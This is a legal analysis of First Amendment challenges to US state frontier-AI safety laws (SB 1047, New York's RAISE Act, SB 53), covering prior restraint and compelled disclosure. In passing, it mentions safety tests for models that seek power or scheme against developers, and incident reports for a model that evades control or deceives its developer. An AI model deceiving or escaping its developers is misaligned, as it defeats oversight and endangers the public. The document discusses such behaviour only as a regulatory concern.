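The distrust of prior restraints comes from English history. Under the Printing Act of 1662, publishers had to submit their works to an official, who could suppress anything he found heretical, seditious or offensive. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that licensing of this kind was the core abuse the First Amendment was directed against.

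Judges can impose prior restraints too. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court threw out an order that barred a publisher from ever again printing a "malicious, scandalous or defamatory" newspaper. The Court allowed for rare exceptions, such as blocking publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime.

The leading case on licensing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* in his Baltimore theater without first submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland convicted him, though it admitted that the film would have received a license.

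The Court reversed the conviction, mostly for practical reasons. A censor's job is to censor, so a board is likely to care less about free expression than an independent court does. Maryland's highest court had overturned the board in every reported case. But in the only case with known dates, the first court ruling took four months and the appeal took six. A theater owner with one film at stake might not go to court, which would make the board's mistake final.

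The Court still let states require theaters to submit films in advance, provided the process included three safeguards. The censor must prove that the film is unprotected. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must grant the license or go to court. The courts must then decide promptly. Three years later, the Court rejected a Chicago procedure that took 50 to 57 days before the case reached a judge.

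Not every licensing scheme for speech needs all of these safeguards. The U.S. Supreme Court's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. Dallas* (1990) concerned licenses for adult bookstores, theaters and similar businesses. The police chief had 30 days to approve an application but could not do so until health, fire and building inspectors had approved the premises, and the inspectors had no deadline. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three justices, said that a licensing scheme for speech is invalid if it gives officials unlimited discretion or unlimited time. She would not have made the city go to court to defend a refusal, because the city checked applicants' general qualifications without judging what they sold, and because a business owner has a strong incentive to appeal. Three other justices agreed that the scheme was invalid but would have required all the *Freedman* safeguards.

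The rules are looser still for permits that don't depend on the content of speech. In *Thomas*, Chicago required permits for park events of more than 50 people, and campaigners for legal marijuana sued after the city refused some of their rallies. The Court unanimously upheld the rule, which applied equally to picnics and soccer games and listed 13 grounds for refusal, none of which concerned what a speaker might say. The city still needed adequate standards and effective review by a court.

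One of the grounds the Court found specific enough was "an unreasonable danger to the health or safety" of people in the park. SB 1047 and the first RAISE text barred releases that posed an "unreasonable risk," so a state defending either one would probably cite this passage. A challenger could answer that officials have long experience judging whether a crowd will get hurt, but almost none judging whether a new model will help someone start an epidemic.

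A law that bans speech and penalizes violations usually isn't a prior restraint. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), the government took a man's chain of adult stores and theaters after a jury convicted him of obscenity and racketeering offenses. He called this a prior restraint because it closed his business. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed because he could open a new store without anybody's approval. It defined prior restraints as administrative and judicial orders that forbid speech in advance, and gave injunctions as a classic example. Under an ordinary obscenity ban, booksellers still have to decide whether a magazine is obscene, and they risk prison if they get it wrong.

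### The claim against SB 1047

The trade group Chamber of Progress made the prior restraint objection most directly. Its undated campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, calls the bill a "form of unconstitutional prior restraint on the creation of speech – in this case, code." The page attacks the spring 2024 text, under which developers would have certified their models under penalty of perjury.

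The page's only legal support is its statement that the Supreme Court has consistently protected electronic communications, including programming languages, for which it cites *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) and *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. But *Reno* was about indecent material on the internet and *Brown* about violent video games, and neither decided whether programming languages are speech. The laws in both cases punished people after the fact, so neither case supports the prior restraint part of the claim. *Bernstein* would have been a better choice because the panel struck down a licensing rule as a prior restraint, though its opinion has no legal force.

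The phrase "creation of speech" fits the spring text, which could have stopped a developer from training a model. But the page doesn't identify an official whose approval the developer needed. The developer itself decided whether it could certify the model.

Chamber of Progress (2024) made a better version of the argument in its March 11, 2024 letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee, though the letter doesn't mention speech. The group wrote that certification looked "effectively impossible" because a developer had to vouch for a model before training it and account for changes that outside experts might make later. It added that the bill's "transparent aim" seemed to be halting the development of covered models. If nobody can honestly sign a certificate, requiring one works like a ban, even if no official ever refuses permission.

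How much this matters depends on whether a developer wanted to publish its weights. One that kept them private could rely on the precautions, but one that wanted to publish them probably had no realistic option except the certificate. The threat of a perjury charge would have made executives nervous, although perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, so an honest mistake about a model wouldn't count.

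Jess Miers, a law professor and former Chamber of Progress lawyer, made a related argument in Techdirt's *SB 1047* while the final bill was on Newsom's desk. She relied on *Bernstein* for a constitutional right to code and didn't use the term prior restraint. Her article describes the bill as still banning release unless a developer could certify its model, a condition the legislature had removed months earlier.

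### Self-certification and the burn ban

Senator Wiener told the Assembly privacy committee that developers didn't need the government's permission. Under *Alexander*, this is a good answer to the prior-restraint objection for both the spring and August texts. But according to the CalMatters transcript, he opened the same speech by accepting the June amendments, which included an auditor's certificate. An auditor who can hold up a release looks a lot like Maryland's film board, except that the auditor is private. CalChamber's Ronak Daylami told the committee that the bill's "simple assessment" was a roundabout way to regulate the technology itself.

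By August, SB 1047 no longer included the auditor's certificate. According to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the later text gave developers 30 days to report a new deployment to the Attorney General, so the state might have learned of a release only after it happened. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* describes a limit on when the Attorney General could sue as the bill's most significant amendment.

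The Attorney General could still have asked a judge for an injunction. If release is speech, an order against releasing a particular model would be a classic prior restraint, and the state would need far better evidence to get one than to collect a fine. But the decision would come from a judge who had heard both sides, which is what the Court called for in *Freedman*.

The broader reply is that prior restraint doctrine applies only if release is speech. States license pharmacies and inspect elevators without having to meet *Freedman*'s requirements. If Rozenshtein is right that weights generally aren't speech, ordinary administrative law would let a state require a permit to publish them. A court could also block a permit rule for some types of model and not others. The Dallas ordinance in *FW/PBS* covered escort agencies, which apparently had no First Amendment protection, and the ruling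 blocked the license requirement only for businesses engaged in protected speech. By the same reasoning, a permit rule could stay in force for a model that controls factory robots even if a court blocked it for chatbots.

Salib and colleagues don't discuss prior restraint by name, but they concede that rejecting certificates unread or setting deliberately impossible standards might be unconstitutional. They treat both practices as failures of tailoring under intermediate scrutiny. Both also resemble old licensing abuses, and the licensing cases support a more direct objection, because either practice would turn self-certification into a permit system in which officials never grant permits.

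The comparison between a standard that no developer can meet yet and a burn ban in a dry year is apt in one respect, since a burn ban doesn't require an official to approve each fire. But a burn ban ends when it rains, while a company that has to shelve a model until safety methods improve could wait for years. O'Connor objected to indefinite delay in *FW/PBS*, but inspectors caused that delay. Here the cause would be the developer's own inability to make its model safe, and a court might well find that difference decisive.

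That leaves only a small difference between a standard that is impossible to meet for now and one that the state made impossible on purpose. Salib and colleagues saw no sign that SB 1047's standard was deliberately impossible. Chamber of Progress had alleged almost exactly that three months earlier, but its only evidence was the difficulty of the standard.

### Mark and Scher on government approval

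None of the three bills, in its final form, required developers to get a state agency's approval for a model. Mark and Scher consider what would happen if developers needed a federal agency's approval to train a model, release its weights, or offer access through an API, the interface that lets customers' software use a model. Their examples of similar agencies are those that certify aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors.

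They call such a system an administrative prior restraint and think it could survive with four safeguards: clear standards, prompt decisions, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify refusals. They contrast it with a classic prior restraint, an outright ban on publishing something. They count classifying AI research as secret as a classic prior restraint, and say the government would have to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They take this standard from the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971). It comes from Justice Potter Stewart's concurring opinion rather than the opinion of the Court, though courts often use it.

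The government's best precedent for a classic prior restraint is *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal trial judge stopped a magazine from publishing an article that supposedly explained how to build a hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after another newspaper printed similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. Mark and Scher say the case gives no clear support for restraints based on speculative dangers, even existential ones. The case does offer a state a useful comparison, because nobody can take back model weights or a bomb design once they are published. But the judge was considering a particular article, so the order offers little guidance on whether an agency could hold back every frontier model until the agency had finished testing it.

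Their preferred defense of a licensing system is that the safety tests are content-neutral. They argue that the tests look for dangerous conduct, such as seeking power or scheming against developers, and don't aim to censor opinions. But they concede that today's language models mostly produce text, which a tester has to read, and that safety training can change a model in unintended ways and may worsen its political biases. They therefore think a court might find the tests content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

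In that case, they suggest modeling the tests on the safety frameworks of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, to show that the law reaches only serious risks. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* for the point that a danger can be compelling before an attack is imminent. They think a court would find the spread of biological weapons more persuasive than loss of control over AI, which might seem too abstract.

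Mark and Scher are wrong that a content-neutral permit system needs no procedural safeguards. *Thomas*, which they cite, still required adequate standards and effective judicial review. *Humanitarian Law Project* upheld a criminal ban, so it doesn't show that an official may hold up speech in advance. A content-based permit system would probably have to survive strict scrutiny and include the *Freedman* safeguards.

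Mark and Scher want AI developers to prove that their models are safe, just as aviation and drug companies must prove that their products are. Yet their fourth safeguard makes the government justify a refusal. When the evidence about a model is unclear, the first rule would block its release and the second would allow it. O'Connor relaxed the burden for Dallas because the city didn't judge content, but an agency that reads a model's answers about pathogens would have trouble making that claim.

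The speed of review is probably a smaller problem. Chris Painter of METR told the Assembly committee that safety testing takes weeks, so an agency's review could take nearly as long as the 50 to 57 days that were too long for a film. But the Court said in *Freedman* that deadlines could vary with the industry, and that a distributor might submit a film well before its opening date. A company that spends months building a model could also submit it well before release.

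### One model under four rules

Suppose a company plans to release a chatbot on March 1. In testing, the underlying model gave some help with growing a dangerous pathogen, and the company's experts disagree about how much it would help a real attacker. Assume that release is speech, since otherwise there is no prior restraint.

| Rule | Who decides | When | By what standard | How strong the objection is |
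|---|---|---|---|---|
| State permit | A state agency | Before release | Whatever the statute sets, such as no unreasonable risk | Strong, unless the law has clear standards, deadlines and quick court review |
| SB 1047's certificate, spring 2024 | The developer | Before training | Whether it can reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities | Moderate for open weights, weak otherwise |
| RAISE, June 2025 | The developer, then a court if the state sues | Before deployment | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Weak against fines, strong against an injunction |
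| SB 53 | Nobody has to approve the model; the developer publishes a report | Before or at release | Whether the report contains the required information | Very weak |

Mark and Scher classified permits as prior restraints, and Chamber of Progress called SB 1047 a prior restraint. The ratings in the last column and the reasoning below about RAISE and SB 53 are inferences from the Supreme Court's cases. Neither source analyzed RAISE or SB 53 in these terms.

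Under a permit law, the agency could ask for more tests on February 28. Releasing the model the next day would be illegal, even if a judge later found the model harmless. Freedman was in the same position with his film. Good procedures would shorten the wait and give the company a fair hearing, but the company still could not release the model in the meantime.

The test results would be a serious obstacle to SB 1047's certificate, because the company could hardly say that it had excluded the danger. It could add filters and other precautions, decide that no unreasonable risk remained, and release the chatbot on March 1 without waiting for the state to reply. The filters wouldn't help if it also wanted to publish the weights, since users could remove them.

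The June 2025 RAISE text didn't require a certificate. The company's executives would have to decide whether the risk was unreasonable, knowing that a mistake could cost up to $10 million, and they might hold back a lawful model. This burdens speech, and a challenger could raise that burden under intermediate or strict scrutiny or attack the phrase "unreasonable risk" as vague. Under *Alexander*, however, fear of a later penalty doesn't make a law a prior restraint. An injunction on February 28 would be a prior restraint, and with the company's own experts divided, New York might struggle to prove that the release would cause direct and immediate harm.

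SB 53 would let the company release the chatbot as long as it published its report by then, including a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment. The company would comply even if the report described an alarming result. The stronger objection to this duty is that it compels speech, which is a separate issue from prior restraint. SB 53 could also delay the release if the company's published framework promised to withhold any model that gave this kind of help, but the company would have set that condition itself.

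New York's final RAISE text is more vulnerable to a prior-restraint challenge than SB 53 because section 1428 makes operating a frontier model conditional on filing a disclosure statement with a state office. In *Watchtower Bible & Tract Society v. Village of Stratton* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required a permit to promote a cause door to door, even though the village issued permits free and almost automatically. The Court suggested that a rule limited to commercial activity might have fared better, and New York would describe section 1428 as ordinary business registration. The requirement would be much easier to defend if the office had to accept every complete statement, but it would have the same fault as the Dallas ordinance if officials could delay acceptance indefinitely.

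## Whether required safety disclosures are compelled speech

The main First Amendment objection to SB 53 and the final RAISE Act is that they compel speech. A large developer must publish a safety framework and summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, even if it would rather not discuss those subjects.

The First Amendment almost certainly applies to these duties, so the dispute is over how closely a court would examine them. If a safety framework isn't commercial speech, a court would probably apply strict scrutiny. If it is commercial speech and its contents are factual and uncontroversial, the state would ask for the lenient Zauderer test. A developer would reply that Zauderer covers only disclosures that correct deceptive advertising, and that the court should use the more demanding Central Hudson test. The choice of test may decide the case. In *First Amendment Questions for AI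 Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, observe that most disclosure laws survive Zauderer and that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny.

### NetChoice's letter to the governor of New York

After New York's legislature passed the first RAISE text, Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, asked Governor Kathy Hochul on NetChoice's behalf to veto it. Four of the letter's five objections are about inconsistent state laws, misplaced liability, vague standards and lost innovation. The fifth is a single paragraph on compelled speech. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

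1. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit found that California compelled speech when it required online businesses to give opinions about the potential harms of their own services.
2. RAISE would require developers to describe how they "reduce the risk of critical harm."
3. A developer can't do that without giving an opinion on what harm its models might cause and which measures would prevent it.
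4. So RAISE has the same First Amendment problem.

Hedger leaves the third step unstated. He also doesn't say which test a court should apply or why New York would fail it.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. Before offering a new online service that children were likely to use, a business had to write a report on how the service's design could harm them, including by exposing them to harmful content, and then make a timed plan to reduce the risk. The Ninth Circuit rejected California's argument that this regulated business practices rather than speech, applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the court reasoned that the reports weren't commercial speech because businesses had to "opine on and mitigate" the risk of children seeing harmful content.

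A company has to judge other people's writing before it can call a web page harmful to children, and the panel worried that California was using private companies as censors. A safety framework is about the developer's own product, and subjects like the theft of model weights don't involve anybody's speech. Weapons risks are more like the web page case, because a developer has to decide which of its model's answers would be dangerous. Hedger's argument would be stronger if a court accepted Barthold's view that people have a right to read those answers.

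The compelled-speech argument is weaker against the RAISE text that New York finally adopted. The 2025 text called for "reasonable protections" that would "appropriately reduce" the risk, so a developer had to take a position on what was adequate. Under the 2026 text, a developer must explain how it handles each subject, and it can do so by describing its practices.

*NetChoice v. Bonta* would also be much more useful against SB 53 than against the RAISE Act, because it binds federal courts in California but not those in New York, which follow the Second Circuit.

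### Whether a safety framework is commercial speech

The clearest commercial speech is an advertisement, which proposes a sale, but the category can reach further. In *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983), the Supreme Court treated a condom maker's pamphlets about venereal disease as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to a product and had an economic motive. A safety framework also refers to products, and a developer may hope it reassures customers. But it usually isn't meant to sell anything, and it exists partly because the state requires it.

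The Ninth Circuit took a narrow view of the category in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in September 2024. California's AB 587 required large social media companies to post their terms of service and send the Attorney General a report twice a year. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the reports had to cover how a company defined and handled six kinds of content, including hate speech, extremism, misinformation and foreign political interference. X, formerly Twitter, challenged the duty to report on those categories but not the duty to post terms of service.

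The trial judge had upheld the reporting requirement under Zauderer. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that the reports were not commercial speech and that the law would probably fail strict scrutiny. X also had little trouble with the rules on facial challenges, because every covered company had to answer the same questions and the panel therefore found the same problem in every application. A developer could make the same argument about SB 53's reports, and if it succeeded, the state would lose one of its better procedural defenses.

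The most recent ruling concerns two climate disclosure laws that California passed in 2023. Senator Wiener, who later wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, wrote one of them, SB 253 (The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026)). It requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The other, SB 261, requires companies with more than $500 million to report every two years on the financial risks they face from climate change.

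On November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided Ninth Circuit panel reached different results for different duties. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a law firm's account of the decision, describes three holdings:

- Reports on a company's own emissions, and on those from the energy it buys, are commercial speech. The majority compared them to "product warnings in capital markets," because high emissions may warn investors of lower returns. California can keep requiring them for now.
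- Reports on emissions by suppliers, customers and others in a company's supply chain are not commercial speech. They concern "diffuse third-party conduct" and are too far removed from the company's own operations and its dealings with investors.
- The climate risk reports are not commercial speech either, and the whole of SB 261 is probably unconstitutional.

These rulings concern a preliminary injunction, so the trial court could still reach a different result after hearing all the evidence. WilmerHale expected the losing side to seek further review.

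California can use the first holding to defend much of a safety framework, because how a developer tests its models, guards its weights and decides on a release are all parts of its own operations. A supplier's emissions are a weak comparison for the risk that a terrorist will misuse a model, though a challenger would make it because both depend on what outsiders do. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the judges were troubled that outsiders held the data on supply chain emissions, so companies would have to collect it from them or rely on estimates such as industry averages. A developer, however, can test in its own laboratory whether its model gives expert help with a pathogen.

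California will have more trouble saying which transaction the disclosure serves. The majority focused on investors, but SB 53 is mainly meant to protect the people a catastrophe might kill, most of whom will never buy shares or software from the developer. The state could answer that a company whose product may cause a billion dollars of damage is a risky investment and a risky supplier. That is true, but the answer would be stronger if the legislature had written the law with customers or investors in mind. It doesn't matter that some developers are privately owned, because the panel rejected the argument that California should have limited emissions reports to public companies.

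The reports on risks from a model's internal use have the weakest link to commerce, because the developer may never sell that model.

### Facts, judgments and controversy

Even if a safety framework is commercial speech, the Zauderer test requires the information to be factual and uncontroversial. The word "uncontroversial" got little attention until *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about crisis pregnancy centers, which try to persuade women not to have abortions. California required licensed centers to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion, with a phone number. Unlicensed centers had to say they were not licensed medical facilities.

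The Supreme Court ruled against both notices. It refused to apply Zauderer to the first because the notice described the state's services, not the center's own, and because abortion was "anything but an 'uncontroversial' topic." The Court didn't decide whether Zauderer applied to the second notice, since the requirement would fail even under Zauderer. California had shown only a hypothetical risk that women didn't know the centers were unlicensed, and a center with a two-word billboard might have to add a 29-word statement in as many as 13 languages. The Court added that it was not questioning traditional health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

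That last sentence helps a state argue that a safety framework is a kind of product warning. But a challenger could cite the word "hypothetical" against any law about a disaster that hasn't happened.

A year later, in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), the Ninth Circuit still upheld a required warning about a disputed danger. Berkeley required shops to tell customers that carrying a phone in a pocket might expose them to more radiation than federal guidelines allow. The wireless industry objected that nobody had shown that phones were dangerous. The court rejected that objection because the notice was literally true. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, it also said that the notice didn't make shops "take sides in a heated political controversy."

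Later panels were stricter. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe rulings against required cancer warnings for acrylamide, a chemical that forms in some cooked foods, and for the weedkiller glyphosate. Disagreement among scientists was enough to make these warnings controversial, even without a political fight like the one over abortion. California could lose on the same ground, because scientists disagree about catastrophic risk from AI at least as much as they do about glyphosate.

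In all of these warning cases, however, the government wrote the words, whereas SB 53 only sets the subjects that developers must address. A company that thinks its models are harmless doesn't have to publish a warning that they are dangerous. But it does have to form and publish its own view, a requirement that troubled the Ninth Circuit in *X Corp.* and *NetChoice v. Bonta*.

Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be making a distinction they haven't stated openly. Courts seem more suspicious of a disclosure that suggests a product is harmful, or undercuts the company's own message, than of one that tells users how the product works. They advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, connect disclosures to products, and avoid making companies accept the government's framing of a disputed issue. They think that these laws are still defensible but that legislators can't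 assume courts will review them leniently.

The climate ruling in November drew much the same line. At oral argument in January, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit’s SB 261 Oral Argument*, the judges had explored the difference between standardized data and the "judgment-driven narrative" that SB 261 can require. As Morrison Foerster explains the decision, reports of past emissions are factual, while a climate risk report requires a company to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and to take a view on how climate change should affect its plans. The majority called these "subjective ideological assessments," according to WilmerHale.

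The law firm Akerman is more optimistic about AI safety disclosures in its 2026 analysis of Illinois's SB 315, which closely resembles SB 53 but adds yearly outside audits. The firm thinks that frameworks, audit results and incident reports look factual because they describe a company's procedures and past events. It contrasts them with the reports in *X Corp.*, which forced companies to reveal their opinions about hate speech and misinformation. It adds that nobody seems to dispute the importance of having a policy to prevent catastrophes.

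That is true of bioweapons but less true of the rest of the definition. SB 53 and SB 315 both count a model that evades its developer's control as a possible source of catastrophe, and Chamber of Progress had already dismissed the threats in SB 1047 as imagined. The climate ruling, which came after Akerman wrote, also makes Akerman's reading of risk assessments harder to defend.

Much depends on whether SB 53 requires a developer to report its existing policies or create new ones. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, the *X Corp.* panel suggested that a state could require companies to disclose their existing content moderation policies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 similarly, as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risk. If a developer can comply by writing that it doesn't use outside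 assessors, that part of the framework states a fact about the company. If the Attorney General insisted on an actual plan for all ten subjects, the law would be more like the one in *NetChoice v. Bonta*. New York's more demanding wording makes its law slightly closer to the one in *Bonta*.

### Zauderer beyond deceptive advertising

The lawyer in *Zauderer* had left something out of an advertisement, and the required statement fixed that. SB 53 mostly has a different purpose, which is to reduce the chance of a catastrophe. Sokhansanj and Arnold find three approaches in the courts:

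- Many courts apply Zauderer to any factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosure, whatever legitimate purpose the state has. They have used it for warnings about cigarettes and for labels showing where meat comes from.
- Others treat it as an exception to Central Hudson, and sometimes skip it if the law would survive Central Hudson anyway.
- A minority of judges, along with companies that challenge these laws, would confine it to misleading commercial speech.

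*CTIA* belongs to the first group. The Ninth Circuit said protecting health and safety was a good enough reason to require a disclosure. But in the climate case, the panel upheld the requirement that companies report their own emissions under intermediate scrutiny, without deciding whether *Zauderer* applied. A California judge hearing a challenge to SB 53 could do the same.

New York has better precedents on this point. In *New York State Restaurant Association v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), the Second Circuit applied Zauderer to a rule that chain restaurants post calorie counts, though the city's aim was to reduce obesity and nobody had accused the restaurants of deception. In October 2025, a federal judge in Manhattan applied Zauderer in dismissing a retailers' challenge to a New York law that requires stores that set prices with customers' personal data to display a statement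 that an algorithm set the price. The judge found the statement factual and uncontroversial.

But a calorie count is a number, and the pricing law supplies the single sentence it requires. A safety framework is a long document that the developer has to write, so neither ruling helps much in deciding whether its contents are factual.

A closer New York case concerns the state's Hateful Conduct Law, which requires social media networks to let users complain about hateful posts and to publish a policy on how they will respond. Eugene Volokh, who runs a legal blog, sued with two platforms, and a trial judge blocked the law in 2023. In 2025, the Second Circuit asked New York's highest court what the law requires, including whether a network's policy has to mention hateful conduct as the state defines it. The answer also matters for a case about RAISE, because developers must write about "catastrophic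 risk" as New York defines it. That definition, however, is based on deaths and dollar losses, so applying it doesn't require anyone to decide which opinions are hateful.

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which usually litigates against government limits on speech, has defended transparency laws. It filed a brief in xAI's pending appeal over AB 2013, a California law on disclosing training data. The institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that a few large companies control what the public knows about how AI systems work. It says laws that spread accurate information about commercial products help people make decisions "as both consumers and citizens," so courts should review them under a relaxed standard. The institute's press statement, *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*, asks courts to give governments "substantial leeway."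 A coalition of 28 scholars and groups joined another brief supporting California, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026).

Knight's argument has a good basis in *Zauderer*. The Supreme Court protects commercial speech largely because it informs consumers, and it said in *Zauderer* that an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts. So a rule that adds accurate information serves the doctrine's purpose. The argument works well for training data, because a developer either used a dataset or didn't. It's less clear that a forecast about pandemics counts as "accurate information", since nobody can check it.

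In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) suggests that Supreme Court doctrine has been moving away from Knight's position. Mei argues that since the 1970s the Court has shifted from protecting the free circulation of information to protecting editorial autonomy, meaning a speaker's control over what it says and its freedom from having the state's words attributed to it. Once courts treat content moderation as editorial judgment, laws that force companies to explain it become suspect. Mei compares New York's Hateful Conduct Law to the New Hampshire license plates in *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), where the Court held that the state couldn't force drivers to display its motto.

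Mei criticizes this trend and fears that the First Amendment is becoming a "generalized veto on governance itself." The article is about social media platforms and AI-generated content, so its argument applies only to parts of SB 53. A developer could call its choice of refusals and safeguards editorial, but it could hardly make that claim about the physical security of its servers.

### The comparison with securities disclosure

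Akerman compares SB 315 to federal securities law. The state makes companies disclose information and leaves the public to judge which models are good or bad. The comparison also fits SB 53 and RAISE, because their duties are nearly the same apart from the audit.

Securities law offers a fairly good answer to the objection that a forecast can never count as an ordinary commercial disclosure. Public companies have to publish their main business risks every year, and these are predictions. The Supreme Court has long mentioned the exchange of information about securities as something governments can regulate without violating the First Amendment. If the objection were right, a large part of securities regulation would be vulnerable to First Amendment challenge.

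In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit reviewed a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule that required companies to explain why they were buying back their own shares. The court struck the rule down because the agency had mishandled public comments, but it rejected the First Amendment claim. It applied *Zauderer* and treated a company's reasons for a buyback as factual. By that logic, a developer's reasons for choosing a safety threshold could also be factual, even though choosing it took judgment.

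Other courts have been less willing to uphold disclosure rules. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the D.C. Circuit struck down a rule requiring companies to say that some of their products had not been "found to be DRC conflict free," meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The court limited *Zauderer* to advertising and point-of-sale labels, and thought the phrase forced companies to confess moral responsibility for a war. SB 53 doesn't require such a confession, but a safety framework falls outside the D.C. Circuit's reading of *Zauderer* because it isn't an advertisement or a label.

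The bigger problem is that California has already tried the comparison to financial risk reporting and lost. The state modeled SB 261 on that kind of reporting, and one brief defending the law, *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* (2025), argued that it required "factual and non-misleading information about corporate climate risks." The Ninth Circuit didn't accept that argument. A report on climate risks to a company is arguably closer to ordinary securities disclosure than a report on the risks an AI model creates for everybody else.

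California can still distinguish SB 53 from SB 261. SB 261 required companies to report how the weather, future legislation and public opinion might affect them, whereas SB 53 requires developers to report on their own products and what they found in testing them. Developers also assess risk under SB 53 by their own published methods, while the judges objected that SB 261 made companies express contested views within a framework the state prescribed. These are real differences, but the state's definition of catastrophic risk still determines which results a developer has to publish.

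### What a state would have to prove

If a court applied Central Hudson, California would need evidence that publishing frameworks helps. WilmerHale reports that the judges in the climate case relied on studies showing that mandatory reporting had cut companies' own emissions by 7 to 8 percent. A similar study would be hard to do for catastrophes that haven't happened. The state could instead offer evidence of intermediate effects, such as whether companies test more carefully when outsiders can read their methods. Experts could also testify about how disclosure has worked in other dangerous industries.

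The climate ruling also shows the risk of defending a disclosure law as a way to prevent deception. California argued that some companies misled consumers about how green they were. Morrison Foerster reports that the court rejected this argument because the record didn't show that companies discussing climate change routinely misled anyone. The Assembly committee's remark that uneven model cards might give a false impression would probably not be enough by itself to support such a defense.

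Strict scrutiny would be much harder for California to satisfy. The panel thought the state could pursue SB 261's goals in ways that burdened speech less, such as encouraging voluntary disclosure or regulating emissions directly. For frontier AI, California can answer the first suggestion by citing the legislature's finding that voluntary reporting was inconsistent. Direct regulation is harder to reject as an alternative, because the legislature chose transparency as a lighter approach than SB 1047's. A court could conclude that the heavier approach burdened speech less. California would then have to argue that a ban on releasing a model may also burden speech, a claim it would have resisted if it had been defending SB 1047.

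Some details of SB 53 would help the state under any First Amendment test. Developers can put the required transparency report in a system card or model card, which many already publish, and can redact trade secrets and security details. Akerman estimates that the $500 million revenue threshold, which SB 315 shares with SB 53, limits coverage to perhaps a dozen companies. By comparison, the Dispute Index reports the court's estimate that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies.

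### Sorting the duties

The table lists the main duties in SB 53. The last column covers only the works by Hedger, Akerman, and Sokhansanj and Arnold.

| Duty | Fact or judgment | Public or confidential | Speech or conduct | Who discusses it as a speech issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Mostly fact about the company's policies | Public | Speech | Hedger on the 2025 RAISE text; Akerman on the Illinois version; Sokhansanj and Arnold in general terms |
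| Summarize catastrophic risk assessments | Mostly judgment | Public for released models, confidential for internal use | Speech | Sokhansanj and Arnold, only through their general advice on facts and judgments |
| Report a critical safety incident | Mostly fact | Confidential | Speech to the state | Akerman, briefly, on the Illinois version |
| Avoid false or misleading statements | Either | Applies to any such statement | A limit on speech | None of them |
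| Follow one's own framework | Neither | Neither | Conduct | None of them |

A developer might write in its framework that it tests whether each new model can help users with pathogens, and that it won't release one that scores above a certain level. That statement is true or false regardless of anyone's views on pandemics. The developer must also review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish a justification within 30 days. A justification is closer to opinion, but the Fifth Circuit's reasoning about buybacks would help the state. This duty has a fairly good chance of surviving, especially for subjects like the security of model weights.

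The summary of a risk assessment might say that the new model adds little to the risk of an epidemic. That is a prediction on a disputed subject, and after the climate ruling, the requirement to disclose it is the part of SB 53 most open to challenge. The state's best reply is that the law requires the company to report what it concluded, which is a historical fact even if the conclusion is an opinion. But California could have said the same about SB 261. A judge might uphold the requirement to disclose test results and the role of outside evaluators, which are plainly factual, but not the company's overall conclusion.

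Under SB 53, summaries about internal use go only to the Office of Emergency Services, but confidential filings can still be compelled speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, which involved confidential reports on children's safety, the Ninth Circuit said that the First Amendment can apply even when a company has to speak only to the government. Confidentiality still reduces the burden, since the company doesn't have to criticize its own product in public. Of SB 53's requirements, these summaries look most like the reports in *NetChoice*, and neither Hedger nor Sokhansanj and Arnold discuss them.

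Incident reports are easier to defend. According to the Assembly committee, the state's form asks for the incident's date and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. It also asks whether the incident involved internal use and why it qualifies as a critical safety incident. Only explaining why it qualifies takes much judgment. That would be simple after a death but harder if a model had deceived its developer, because deception counts only if it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Governments already require reports of workplace deaths and plane crashes, and a court would be reluctant to cast doubt on those rules.

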